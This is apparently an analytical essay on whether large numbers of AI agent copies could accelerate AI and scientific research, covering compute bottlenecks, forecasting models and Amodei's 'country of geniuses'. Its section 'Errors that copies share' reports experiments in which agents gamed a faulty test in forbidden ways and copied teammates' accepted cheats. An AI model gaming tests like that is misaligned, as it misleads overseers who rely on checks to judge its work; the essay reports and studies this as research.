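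According to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents had their proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI sells to the public, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and to verify it.

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours make 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work. They wrote about 130 billion tokens, which equals about 500 years of continuous thought at Steinhardt's human thinking rate. If all 10,000 worked throughout, each averaged 41 tokens a second, or five times human speed, as Steinhardt forecast for 2030. Together they equaled about 49,000 human-equivalents, half a percent of OpenBrain's workforce in March 2027 by the same measure.

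OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents used across all the problems they attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. Navier–Stokes would account for about $6.5 million of that.

The search for a proof suits a large number of copies because failures do little harm. One correct proof is enough, and a computer can check it regardless of who wrote it, so no supervisor has to read the failures. Nobody has to wait for a laboratory experiment either. If each of 10,000 independent attempts has a one in 10,000 chance of success, the group has a 63% chance of solving the problem, even though nearly every attempt fails. An unreliable copy can therefore still be worth running.

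Besides making separate attempts, these agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, about three per agent per hour, or one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. So the result is also evidence that thousands of agents can exchange a great deal of information and still make progress.

It is weaker evidence about how much adding agents helps. A single run can't show how much the last 9,000 agents contributed. Measuring that would require giving the same problem to groups of different sizes. Research that Genewein and colleagues cite describes a tradeoff in which a larger group finishes sooner but uses more tokens in total. How good the tradeoff is depends on how far the task can be split and how the group is organized.

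Credit for the solution is also in dispute, so it isn't clear how much of it came from the agents. Axios says the controversy raises the question of whether researchers can safely use the leading companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. If part of the approach came from outside, the run is better evidence of what many agents can do with a promising idea than of how well they find one.

### Errors that copies share

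Research on AI rarely has a check as dependable as Lean. Tests of code can be wrong, and a result can look good for the wrong reasons. Aschenbrenner's answer was to use more copies, and he imagined 1,000 automated researchers spending a month's worth of effort checking the code before an experiment starts. How much this helps depends on whether the copies make different mistakes. If each reviewer has an independent 10% chance of missing a bug, three reviewers will all miss it one time in a thousand. But if they miss it because of something in their shared weights, the thousandth reviewer is no more likely to find it than the first.

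Agents can also pick up bad practices from each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked on programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could honestly submit correct code or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

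In the team experiments, agents could open a file showing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been accepted or rejected. The table gives the main results, most of them for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna model.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team file in the first round | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
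| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after review by an AI, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The 33% in the first round came from one sentence in the team instructions, that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 cheated.

Agents seem to have treated an accepted cheat both as permission to cheat and as an example of how to do it. They often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The agents that still cheated may have done so because they could see in the file how to pass a test that honest code could not pass. Catching a bad result may therefore not be enough if other copies can still read it.

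Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest work. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

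Some of the remedies take little effort. In the networks, warnings from the honest agents held the cheating rate at 12% after three rounds. In a smaller experiment with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But 82% still cheated if the warning came after the file had marked the cheat as accepted.

Being able to start fresh copies also helps. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

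These percentages don't predict how often automated researchers would cheat, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results also varied greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. If a company staffs its research with copies of one model, every copy has that model's weaknesses, whereas a human research group is unlikely to consist entirely of people who would copy a cheat.

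## From research labour to research progress

Even copies that never repeated each other's work would have to test their ideas. In AI research, that usually means using chips to train a model, often a small one, and measuring how well it performs. Suppose a laboratory has 500 researchers and 500,000 chips for experiments, or 1,000 chips per researcher. If 100 million copies shared those chips, there would be one chip for every 200 copies. The copies could keep thinking while they waited, so the pace of research would depend on how far thinking can replace experiments.

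In *What will GPT 2030 look like*, Steinhardt named the time and computation needed for experiments as an obstacle to using the digital workforce, along with its uneven skills and need for supervision. Simulated workers still have to collect data from the world, but he didn't estimate how much of an obstacle this would be. He expected that people would still choose the experiments and judge the results in 2030.

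Aschenbrenner's copies do those jobs too, but they still need compute. In *Situational Awareness*, he calls limited compute for experiments probably the most important bottleneck, and so he claims only a tenfold speedup from a million times more research effort. He didn't calculate the ten from the million. It is his judgment of how much more the copies could learn from each unit of compute than people do, and he gives several reasons for it:

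- Researchers can test many ideas on small models. By his projections, a company's training cluster would soon be able to run 100,000 experiments on the scale of GPT-4 in a year.
- Copies could waste fewer runs. Colleagues at AI laboratories agreed with him that avoiding bugs and running only informative experiments would save three to ten times the compute on most projects.
- Copies could learn to predict results. An intern told him about suggesting experiment after experiment to a senior researcher, who could already say how each would turn out.
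- Every gain in efficiency would let the copies run more experiments on the same chips.

These gains overlap, since a researcher who predicts results well has already stopped running uninformative experiments, but a tenfold gain doesn't require all of them. Aschenbrenner expected the speedup to grow from 1.5x or 2x with AI engineers in 2026 or 2027, to 3x when AI could do over 90% of a researcher's job, and to 10x in 2028 or 2029.

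### Labor and compute in one equation

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, adapt a standard model of economic growth to this problem:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, and dA/dt is how fast that quality improves. K is experiment compute, and L is research labor, which includes both people and copies. The exponent φ (phi) sets how past progress affects further progress. If φ is below one, ideas get harder to find, so the same effort produces a smaller percentage improvement as algorithms get better. The parallelization penalty λ now applies to labor and compute together, and θ (theta) is a constant.

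The function F combines labor and compute into a single quantity of research effort:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ (gamma) sets the relative importance of compute. The parameter that matters most is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labor can replace compute. If σ is above one, enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. Below one, there is a ceiling that no amount of labor can break through. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and trucks. (At exactly one, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).)

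Suppose labor rises 1,000-fold while compute stays fixed. Let K and L both start at one, with equal weights and no parallelization penalty.

With easy substitution, say σ = 2.58, ρ is 0.61. L^ρ is then 69, its average with K^ρ (which is still one) is 35, and raising 35 to the power 1/ρ gives 330, so a thousandfold increase in labor makes research 330 times as fast. With hard substitution, say σ = 0.71, ρ is −0.4. L^ρ is then only 0.063, the average is 0.53, and raising that to the power −2.5 gives 4.9, so the same increase in labor makes research about five times as fast.

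| σ | Speedup from 1,000 times the labor | Speedup from 1,000,000 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 | 320,000 | None |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Duplicated work among the copies would reduce all of these speedups. If λ were 0.5, each speedup would be the square root of the figure in the table, so 330 would become 18 and 4.9 would become 2.2.

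On the table's assumptions, Aschenbrenner's tenfold speedup from a million times the labor corresponds to a σ of about 0.77, so his headline figure already reflects a severe compute bottleneck. At that value, a thousand times the labor would make research seven times as fast, and another thousandfold increase would raise this only to ten times.

The table gives the speedup on the day the labour arrives. Later progress depends on φ and on L, which grows along with A because better algorithms reduce the compute each copy needs. If φ is 0.5 and effort stays constant, a 100-fold improvement in algorithms cuts their growth rate to a tenth. With easy substitution, the same improvement also allows 100 times as many copies, which more than compensates, and progress keeps accelerating. With the same φ but σ at 0.71, effort can never exceed 5.7 times its starting level, and progress returns to its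 original pace by the time algorithms have improved 32-fold.

Whitfill and Wu derive the general conditions for progress to keep accelerating without more hardware. If σ is above one, φ + λ must exceed one. If σ is below one, φ must exceed one, which they find fairly implausible because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI help.

### How *AI 2027* gets its multipliers

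The 2027 scenario measures the pace of research with a progress multiplier, the number of weeks a company would need without AI help to make the progress it makes in one week with AI help, at the same computing capacity. The multiplier reaches 4x in March 2027 with superhuman coders, 10x by the middle of the year, and about 50x in September with superhuman researchers.

*Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), gives the reasoning behind these figures. It estimates multipliers for a series of milestones, beginning with the superhuman coder. The company can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has researchers, and each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder.

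They suppose this speeds up coding about 100-fold. Research speeds up far less, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to choose them and interpret the results. Most of the gain comes from using the chips better:

| Source of the gain or loss | Estimated effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|
| Concentrating chips on the most urgent project | 1.5x to 3x |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2x to 2x |
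| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2x to 2x |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1x to 1.5x |
| Blind spots that the copies share | 0.8x to 1x |

The first item is the largest and least obvious. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that if a team that normally has a fifth of the company's chips got all of them, it would go only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would do little useful work while the team wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the team could go nearly five times as fast. The combined estimate is 5.8x, which they round down to 5x.

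They settled on 25x for AI that matches the best human researcher at everything. Extending the same kind of list gave 417x, which they rejected as too high. They acknowledge that this casts some doubt on the 5x as well.

Kokotajlo and Lifland considered how researchers would cope with less compute. A researcher sped up 30 times has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thought. Drawing on two informal polls, they guessed that researchers at a leading company would work at 40% of their usual speed with a tenth of the compute, and extrapolated this to 22% with a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is about 7x. (The extrapolation should give 26%, which would make it nearly 8x.) They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best. They roughly halved the result because copies lack the diversity of a human staff, which left 26x.

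Without the adjustments for skill and diversity, 900 times as much labour makes research 21 times as fast. This speedup falls between the rows for σ = 1 and σ = 0.83 in the example above. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore expect extra labour to speed up research much more than Aschenbrenner's tenfold figure implies.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also used interviews that the research organization Forethought conducted in March 2024 for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* Five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined their company with 30 AI copies of each person, all thinking 30 times as fast. Their guesses for the speedup ranged from 1.5x to 20x and averaged about 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average, because the interviewees were asked about all AI progress and about half of that comes from more training compute. They again multiplied by 2.5 for skill,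 which gave 24x.

They were surprised that 26x and 24x came out so close. This is less surprising because both include the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight friends who work or have worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The later milestones depend on that survey even more. Its median answer was that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if all its staff had the research taste of its best employee instead of its median one. Research taste here means skill at choosing which questions and experiments to pursue and at drawing the right conclusions from them. The supplement defines a superintelligent researcher as better than the best human by twice the gap between the best and median employees. Two gaps multiply progress by 3.25 squared, or about ten, so the multiplier rises from 25x to 250x. General superintelligence gets 2,000x. Nobody has observed a researcher at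 these levels, so the supplement is extrapolating from differences between people to minds better than any person's.

The scenario's figures are roughly consistent with the supplement's. Its 10x in June lies between the supplement's 5x for March and 25x for August, and its 50x in September lies between the 25x for August and the 250x for November's AI.

To get dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long each step would take people on their own, then used the multiplier to shorten that time. Going from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher would take people about four years, or about four months with the multiplier. The next step drops from 19 years to about four months, and the last from 95 years to two months. They were extremely uncertain about the last step, and their 80% range ran from 2.4 years to a million years of human work.

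Critics of such high multipliers often cite Amdahl's law, which implies that any part of research AI can't shorten, such as gathering data from people, limits the speed of the whole. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that AI could also choose better experiments, so that each pass through the slow part yields more information. This gets around the limit, but it makes the high multipliers depend almost entirely on how good research taste can become.

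### Researchers without chips

James Bradbury objects that tens of thousands of academics add little to progress at the leading laboratories, which is an argument for a low σ. He thinks the academics lack compute, and that compute, not labour, therefore limits progress.

Aschenbrenner replies that the academics differ from laboratory staff in other ways. He thinks only a few thousand of them are as good as the perhaps one thousand people who do most of this work at the laboratories. Until recently, most academics weren't studying language models. Those who were didn't know which problems mattered at the frontier, and they often compared their ideas with badly tuned baselines, so nobody could tell whether an improvement was real. As a counterexample, he says Google DeepMind was rumored to have far more experiment compute than OpenAI, yet didn't seem to be far ahead in algorithms.

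His replies show that academia is a poor test of the compute bottleneck, but not that the bottleneck is weak. The DeepMind comparison would be better evidence if it didn't rely on a rumor about one company's chips and an impression of both companies' algorithms.

### Estimates of how far labor replaces compute

Researchers at Epoch AI know of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they base their sceptical case on other industries. Oberfield and Raval (2014) put the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. The Epoch researchers argue that with this value, an explosion driven by software alone would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, quotes their argument at length.

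Davidson wasn't sure where the "tenfold" figure came from. The equation above gives roughly tenfold if σ is 0.71 and φ is 0.25. Research effort could then rise to at most 5.7 times its original level, about enough to offset the added difficulty of finding further improvements once algorithms are ten times better. With a lower φ, the explosion would end sooner.

Davidson has several replies. The manufacturing studies typically compare situations in which the ratio of labor to capital differs by about a factor of two, whereas automation would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods are higher, perhaps because people need time to invent ways of working that suit the new balance of labor and capital. Fast-thinking AIs might do that within days or weeks.

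Davidson also finds the implied ceilings on the speed-up too low. A σ of 0.71 means that trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up today's progress by no more than a factor of six. Davidson, who had talked to AI researchers about what could be done with unlimited labor, thought any ceiling below ten implausible. Looking at the ceiling is a good way to make the parameter concrete, but as he notes, someone who believes in the bottleneck can accept a low one.

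He concluded that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. In the worked example, a thousandfold increase in labor would then make research 10 to 32 times faster. A 2025 report by Eth and Davidson on software-driven takeoff had used a σ of 1, which he now considered a bit too high. He gave a 10–40% chance that software alone would raise effective compute 100,000-fold within a year. Aschenbrenner considers a gain of that size highly plausible, and he cites Davidson's earlier work as reaching conclusions similar to his own.

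Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on staff, wages, compute and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. The more the companies responded by using more compute per researcher, the more easily one must be able to replace the other. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, well into the range where an explosion is possible.

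They then accounted for experiments getting more expensive as models grow. If researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, progress depends on how many such experiments the company can afford, and cheaper chips don't help much when each experiment needs far more of them. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour produces no extra progress without more experiments.

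The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that fraction wouldn't matter much if the true fraction stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be off. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a more recent economic model of AI research, notes that experiment compute could be a bottleneck and leaves that possibility to future work.

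Davidson had already argued against the assumption behind the lower estimate. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, but algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. That is good evidence against a σ of zero, but it doesn't show that labor can replace compute, because researchers also gained far more compute for smaller experiments over the same period.

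The same issue affects Aschenbrenner's argument that progress would sustain itself. He estimates that algorithms become 100 times as efficient every four years, while a leading laboratory's research staff has grown perhaps tenfold in the same time. If AI did the research, a 100-fold efficiency gain would allow 100 times as many AI researchers to run, ten times as many as the next 100-fold gain would require.

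But compute also grew during those four years. If experiment compute grew fivefold a year, as it has for the largest training runs, it rose about 600-fold. If labor and compute count equally and σ = 1, total research effort rose about 80-fold. After automation, running 100 times as many copies on a fixed supply of chips would raise effort only tenfold, far short of the 80-fold increase needed to keep up the pace.

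Forecasters often express this as r, the number of times AI software doubles in quality for each doubling of research effort. Aschenbrenner's figures imply an r of 2, and including compute as above lowers it to about 1. Epoch's Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett also think r is near or below 1 after accounting for compute and data. Davidson's estimate fell from 2 in 2022 to 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland used about 4, because they think efficiency measures miss abilities that older algorithms couldn't have reached with any amount of compute.

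### Research taste on a single chip

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how well AI uses experiment compute. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models and human experts the same eight research problems, which included selecting training data and defending models against adversarial prompts. Participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for all participants, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip.

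Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), typically matching their results with less than half the computing time.

That is well short of Aschenbrenner's 10x, but it covers only part of what he had in mind. Because people and models used the same coding agent, the 2.3 excludes whatever AI saves by writing better code and avoiding bugs. The models' efficiency has also doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If the trend continued, the best model would reach 10x a little over six months after Opus 5.5.

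The trend may not carry over to a laboratory's most important research, though. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, so the models never had to decide what was worth studying, and each problem had a quick and reliable score. When they hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. The experts had seen the scoring, so the second comparison is unfair to the model, and with four problems the drop could be chance. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring how much compute they used, has been doubling only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

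The models also have weaknesses that would matter more in larger experiments. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a fundamentally new component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so the lack of novelty may be due more to the limit of 40 hours of computing than to the limits of AI.

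They also tested two of the ways Aschenbrenner expected thought to replace experiments. One was predicting results in advance. They gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same project, and had them predict the scores. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the limit set by random variation. At the current rate, the best models would close 90% of it by late 2030.

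The other was thinking longer between experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It became 1.38 times as efficient with compute and cost 53% more, but the range was 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring substitution directly, and the effect looks modest.

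### Speedups inside laboratories

Companies have begun to estimate how much AI speeds up their own staff, but mostly for coding. A 2026 forecast update by the AI Futures Project, the organization behind *AI 2027*, collects the main figures:

- A study by METR found that AI made coding 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them most were less likely to take part.
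- Anthropic's employees put their own speedup at 4x on average in an April 2026 survey. A survey about seven months earlier had given 1.25x.
- Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labor as a whole.

Kokotajlo's own estimate for coding was 2x. He suspected that Anthropic's employees overestimate the benefit, but pointed out that this would explain the rise between the surveys only if the bias had grown too. The earlier survey covered some of the employees who used the company's coding tool most, which makes the rise harder to interpret.

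None of these is a multiplier on research progress. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, making it four times as fast makes the whole job only 1.6 times as fast, close to Greenblatt's estimate. The effect on algorithms would be even smaller if the researcher then had to wait longer for chips. *AI 2027* assumes a larger loss of the same kind, with coding about 100 times as fast making research only four or five times as fast.

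### The revised takeoff model

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has since rebuilt its forecasts around experiment compute in its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025). With Eli Lifland's median settings, the forecast date for the superhuman coder is now December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the old model.

About one year of the delay comes from including experiment compute, which the old timeline model left out. About two more years come from smaller speedups before coding is fully automated. In the old model, the team had unknowingly assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find, and a bug exaggerated the early speedups. Slower growth in compute and staff accounts for another year, and new estimates of other inputs account for the rest.

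The forecast for what happens afterwards also changed. In the old model, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so progress accelerated. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only research taste improves, so acceleration depends on the company getting more chips or other help. The team remains very uncertain, and in 38% of its simulations better taste alone makes successive doublings faster. Overall, Lifland gave a 30% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year and a 60% chance within three.

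The 2026 update changed the takeoff forecast in both directions. The forecasting model now simulates training runs, because a better algorithm improves the AI researchers only after the company has trained an AI with it. This change makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Aschenbrenner raised the same difficulty in 2024. He noted that large training runs take months and suggested that a company might do only a few during an intelligence explosion, with a bigger leap each time.

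Early results from *TasteVal* had the opposite effect, and Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly research taste improves. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated that if their trend held for frontier research, the model's probability that better taste alone would keep shortening the doublings would rise from 51% to 88%. Its median date for superintelligence would move from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

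The team also compared events with the original scenario and found that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, full automation of coding would come in mid-2027. AI's speedup of research was further behind the scenario than most other measures, partly because the team now thinks AI was helping less at the start of the scenario than it had assumed.

The simulated training runs came out of research for the team's newer project, *AI 2040: Plan A*. They also let the team estimate how policies that reduce the compute available for AI development would affect the pace of progress. The harder it is for labor to replace compute, the more these policies would slow research, even at a company with millions of AI copies.

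## What the picture of a country of geniuses adds

Aschenbrenner and the *AI 2027* team mainly asked how a workforce of AI copies would affect AI research. Amodei asked about its effects on medicine and later on national security. In those fields the copies would have to deal with patients, laws and armies as well as chips. Amodei also gives them abilities that Steinhardt didn't expect by 2030.

### Six properties

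Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, defines powerful AI by six properties. The table compares them with Steinhardt's GPT2030.

| Property | Amodei's powerful AI | Steinhardt's GPT2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing | Much better than people at some tasks, such as coding, and worse at others |
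| Access | Everything a person working remotely can use, including video, mouse, keyboard and the internet | Text, images and software tools, plus unusual data such as network traffic |
| Independence | Completes tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary | Does several days' worth of human work before needing to be steered |
| Body | None, but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Control of machines lags behind digital skills |
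| Copies and speed | Millions, each at 10 to 100 times human speed | 1.5 million at human speed, or fewer at five times |
| Cooperation | Copies work separately or together, perhaps with groups specially trained for some tasks | Copies work separately and pool what they learn |

Amodei's definition removes uneven skills and the need for supervision, two of the obstacles that Steinhardt saw. It leaves the time and cost of experiments, and much of Amodei's essay is about how far these would limit the copies.

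The definition is vague about how independent the copies are, because Amodei doesn't say whether a task that takes weeks would take a human or a copy that long. A copy would finish an employee's 40-hour week of work in between 24 minutes and four hours. But if a copy can itself work for a week without help, it does 42 working weeks of human thought at the slow end of Amodei's range of speeds and about eight years' worth at the fast end. A company would need far fewer supervisors if the weeks are the copy's.

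Steinhardt expected his copies to share what they learned, but Amodei's definition leaves this out. Amodei's specially trained groups would have somewhat different weights, so they would be more like members of different professions.

Amodei repeated the definition in January 2026, almost unchanged except that he left out his footnote on speed. The footnote had estimated that 2024 models took a couple of seconds to read a page and perhaps 20 seconds to write one. The bigger change was that he used the definition to make a different argument.

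### A century of biology in a decade

In 2024, Amodei rejected two extreme views. One is that superior intelligence would transform the world within days. The other is that it would add very little, because data and social factors already limit progress. He suggested asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task gains from more intelligence when other things are scarce. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He listed five things that could play the part of the planes:

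- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals don't grow faster because a scientist thinks faster, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may not exist. Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
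- People and institutions impose constraints, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, though both work.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on the energy needed to erase a bit of information.

He expected AI to find ways around most of these limits over time. For example, it might develop tests on cells to replace experiments on live animals, or help improve the clinical trial system.

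Amodei's estimate for biology starts from a small number of discoveries, about one a year, that arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. They are usually new tools for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR, a method of editing genes. Amodei thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. And most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so the AI copies could pursue many at once.

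From this he concludes that powerful AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He expects this progress to eliminate most cancer, cure most mental illness and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years.

The evidence is suggestive, but all of it comes from discoveries that succeeded. Judging how much skill matters would also require knowing how many equally clever people spent their careers on ideas that failed. The evidence also says more about the value of better scientists than about how many are needed. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people, but Amodei infers only a tenfold acceleration, so his count of copies could be wrong by a large factor without changing the conclusion much.

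Amodei is very skeptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten, where the average pace is at least as fast. He finds the second case more plausible because every project has an unavoidable delay while researchers build equipment and run experiments in sequence. If a project needs four rounds of nine months each, it takes three years no matter how many such projects the copies run at once, and none will finish in the first year.

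Clinical trials are a large part of that delay. In 2024 Amodei argued that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. By contrast, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. He thought his forecast allowed for a delay of about a year per drug, since that would leave time for several attempts.

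Amodei's later figure is much less favorable. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process. At that pace, a drug that entered the process in the third year of the compressed century would come out in the tenth or eleventh. He warns that AI would overload the system unless regulators reform it. He argues that they should decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions of a drug's toxicity or correct dose in place of some experiments.

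### If institutions set the pace

Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) argued in response to the first essay that human imperfections and existing legal and institutional constraints are more binding than Amodei allows. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, build a research program on a similar view. They agree that AI will transform society and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of that transformation depends more on how fast people and organizations change than on how capable AI becomes.

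If they are right, the number of geniuses hardly matters. Suppose copies invent ten times as many drugs, but regulators and hospitals can test only twice as many. Patients would get at most twice as many new drugs a year, and a hundred times as many copies would only increase the number of drugs waiting to be tested.

Kapoor and colleagues cite Amodei's compressed century as an example of technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks. That is somewhat unfair to Amodei, who lists human constraints among his five limits and rejects the idea of an overnight transformation. His proposals for drug approval also resemble their agenda. They argue that finding a bottleneck should be the start of the analysis, and ask what prevents computer simulations from replacing some tests on people and animals.

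The remaining disagreement is about how quickly institutions can change. In January 2026, Amodei allowed that many of AI's effects on society could arrive a few years after the technology. At least in medicine, the evidence favors Kapoor and colleagues, because the approval process still typically takes seven or eight years. The COVID vaccines show, however, that regulators can move quickly in an emergency.

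Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is improving equally in every field. They see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the AI research papers that leading AI agents wrote. The Navier–Stokes proof fits this pattern, because a computer could check it. If the gap lasts, the copies might be geniuses at mathematics well before biology. Such results can quickly become outdated, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

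### Fifty million geniuses as a security threat

Regulators can delay a new drug, but a cyberattack needs nobody's approval. Some of the limits that would hold back AI's benefits therefore do little to hold back its misuse. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei imagines a country of 50 million people appearing around 2027, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. For every mental step the rest of the world takes, this country takes ten. He then lists what a national security adviser should ask:

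- What does the country want? Could it dominate the world through weapons, cyberattacks, influence or manufacturing?
- If it simply follows instructions, like a country of mercenaries, could terrorists use some of its people to cause far more destruction than they could alone?
- Could a dictator or a company that built the country use it to seize power?
- If it is peaceful, could its economic success still cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in a few hands?
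- Could the changes it brings destabilize the world indirectly?

Amodei thinks a competent official would probably call the imaginary country of geniuses the most serious national security threat in a century, "possibly ever". Fortune (2026) reported the phrase as a warning about AI itself. In the essay, it comes from an imaginary report about that country, though Amodei clearly means it to apply to AI.

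The figure of 50 million is only illustrative, and Amodei introduces it with "Imagine, say". By June he was imagining 100 million geniuses, and he assigned ten million each to military strategy, making drones, weapons research and so on.

If either figure is meant literally, running that many copies would take an enormous amount of hardware. The copies also think ten times as fast as people, so 50 million of them would do the thinking of 500 million people. Fifty million copies would use at least 29% of the worldwide capacity Li and Bye estimated, and more than all of it at the low end of their range. One company's datacenter couldn't hold that many copies by 2027.

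Amodei is also imprecise about speed. He justifies the tenfold advantage by saying that AI can operate hundreds of times faster than people, but the definition he quotes earlier in the same essay says 10 to 100 times. This imprecision doesn't weaken the argument much, since an adviser would have the same questions about a country of five million. The main exception is mass unemployment, because the number of jobs at risk depends partly on how much work the copies can do.

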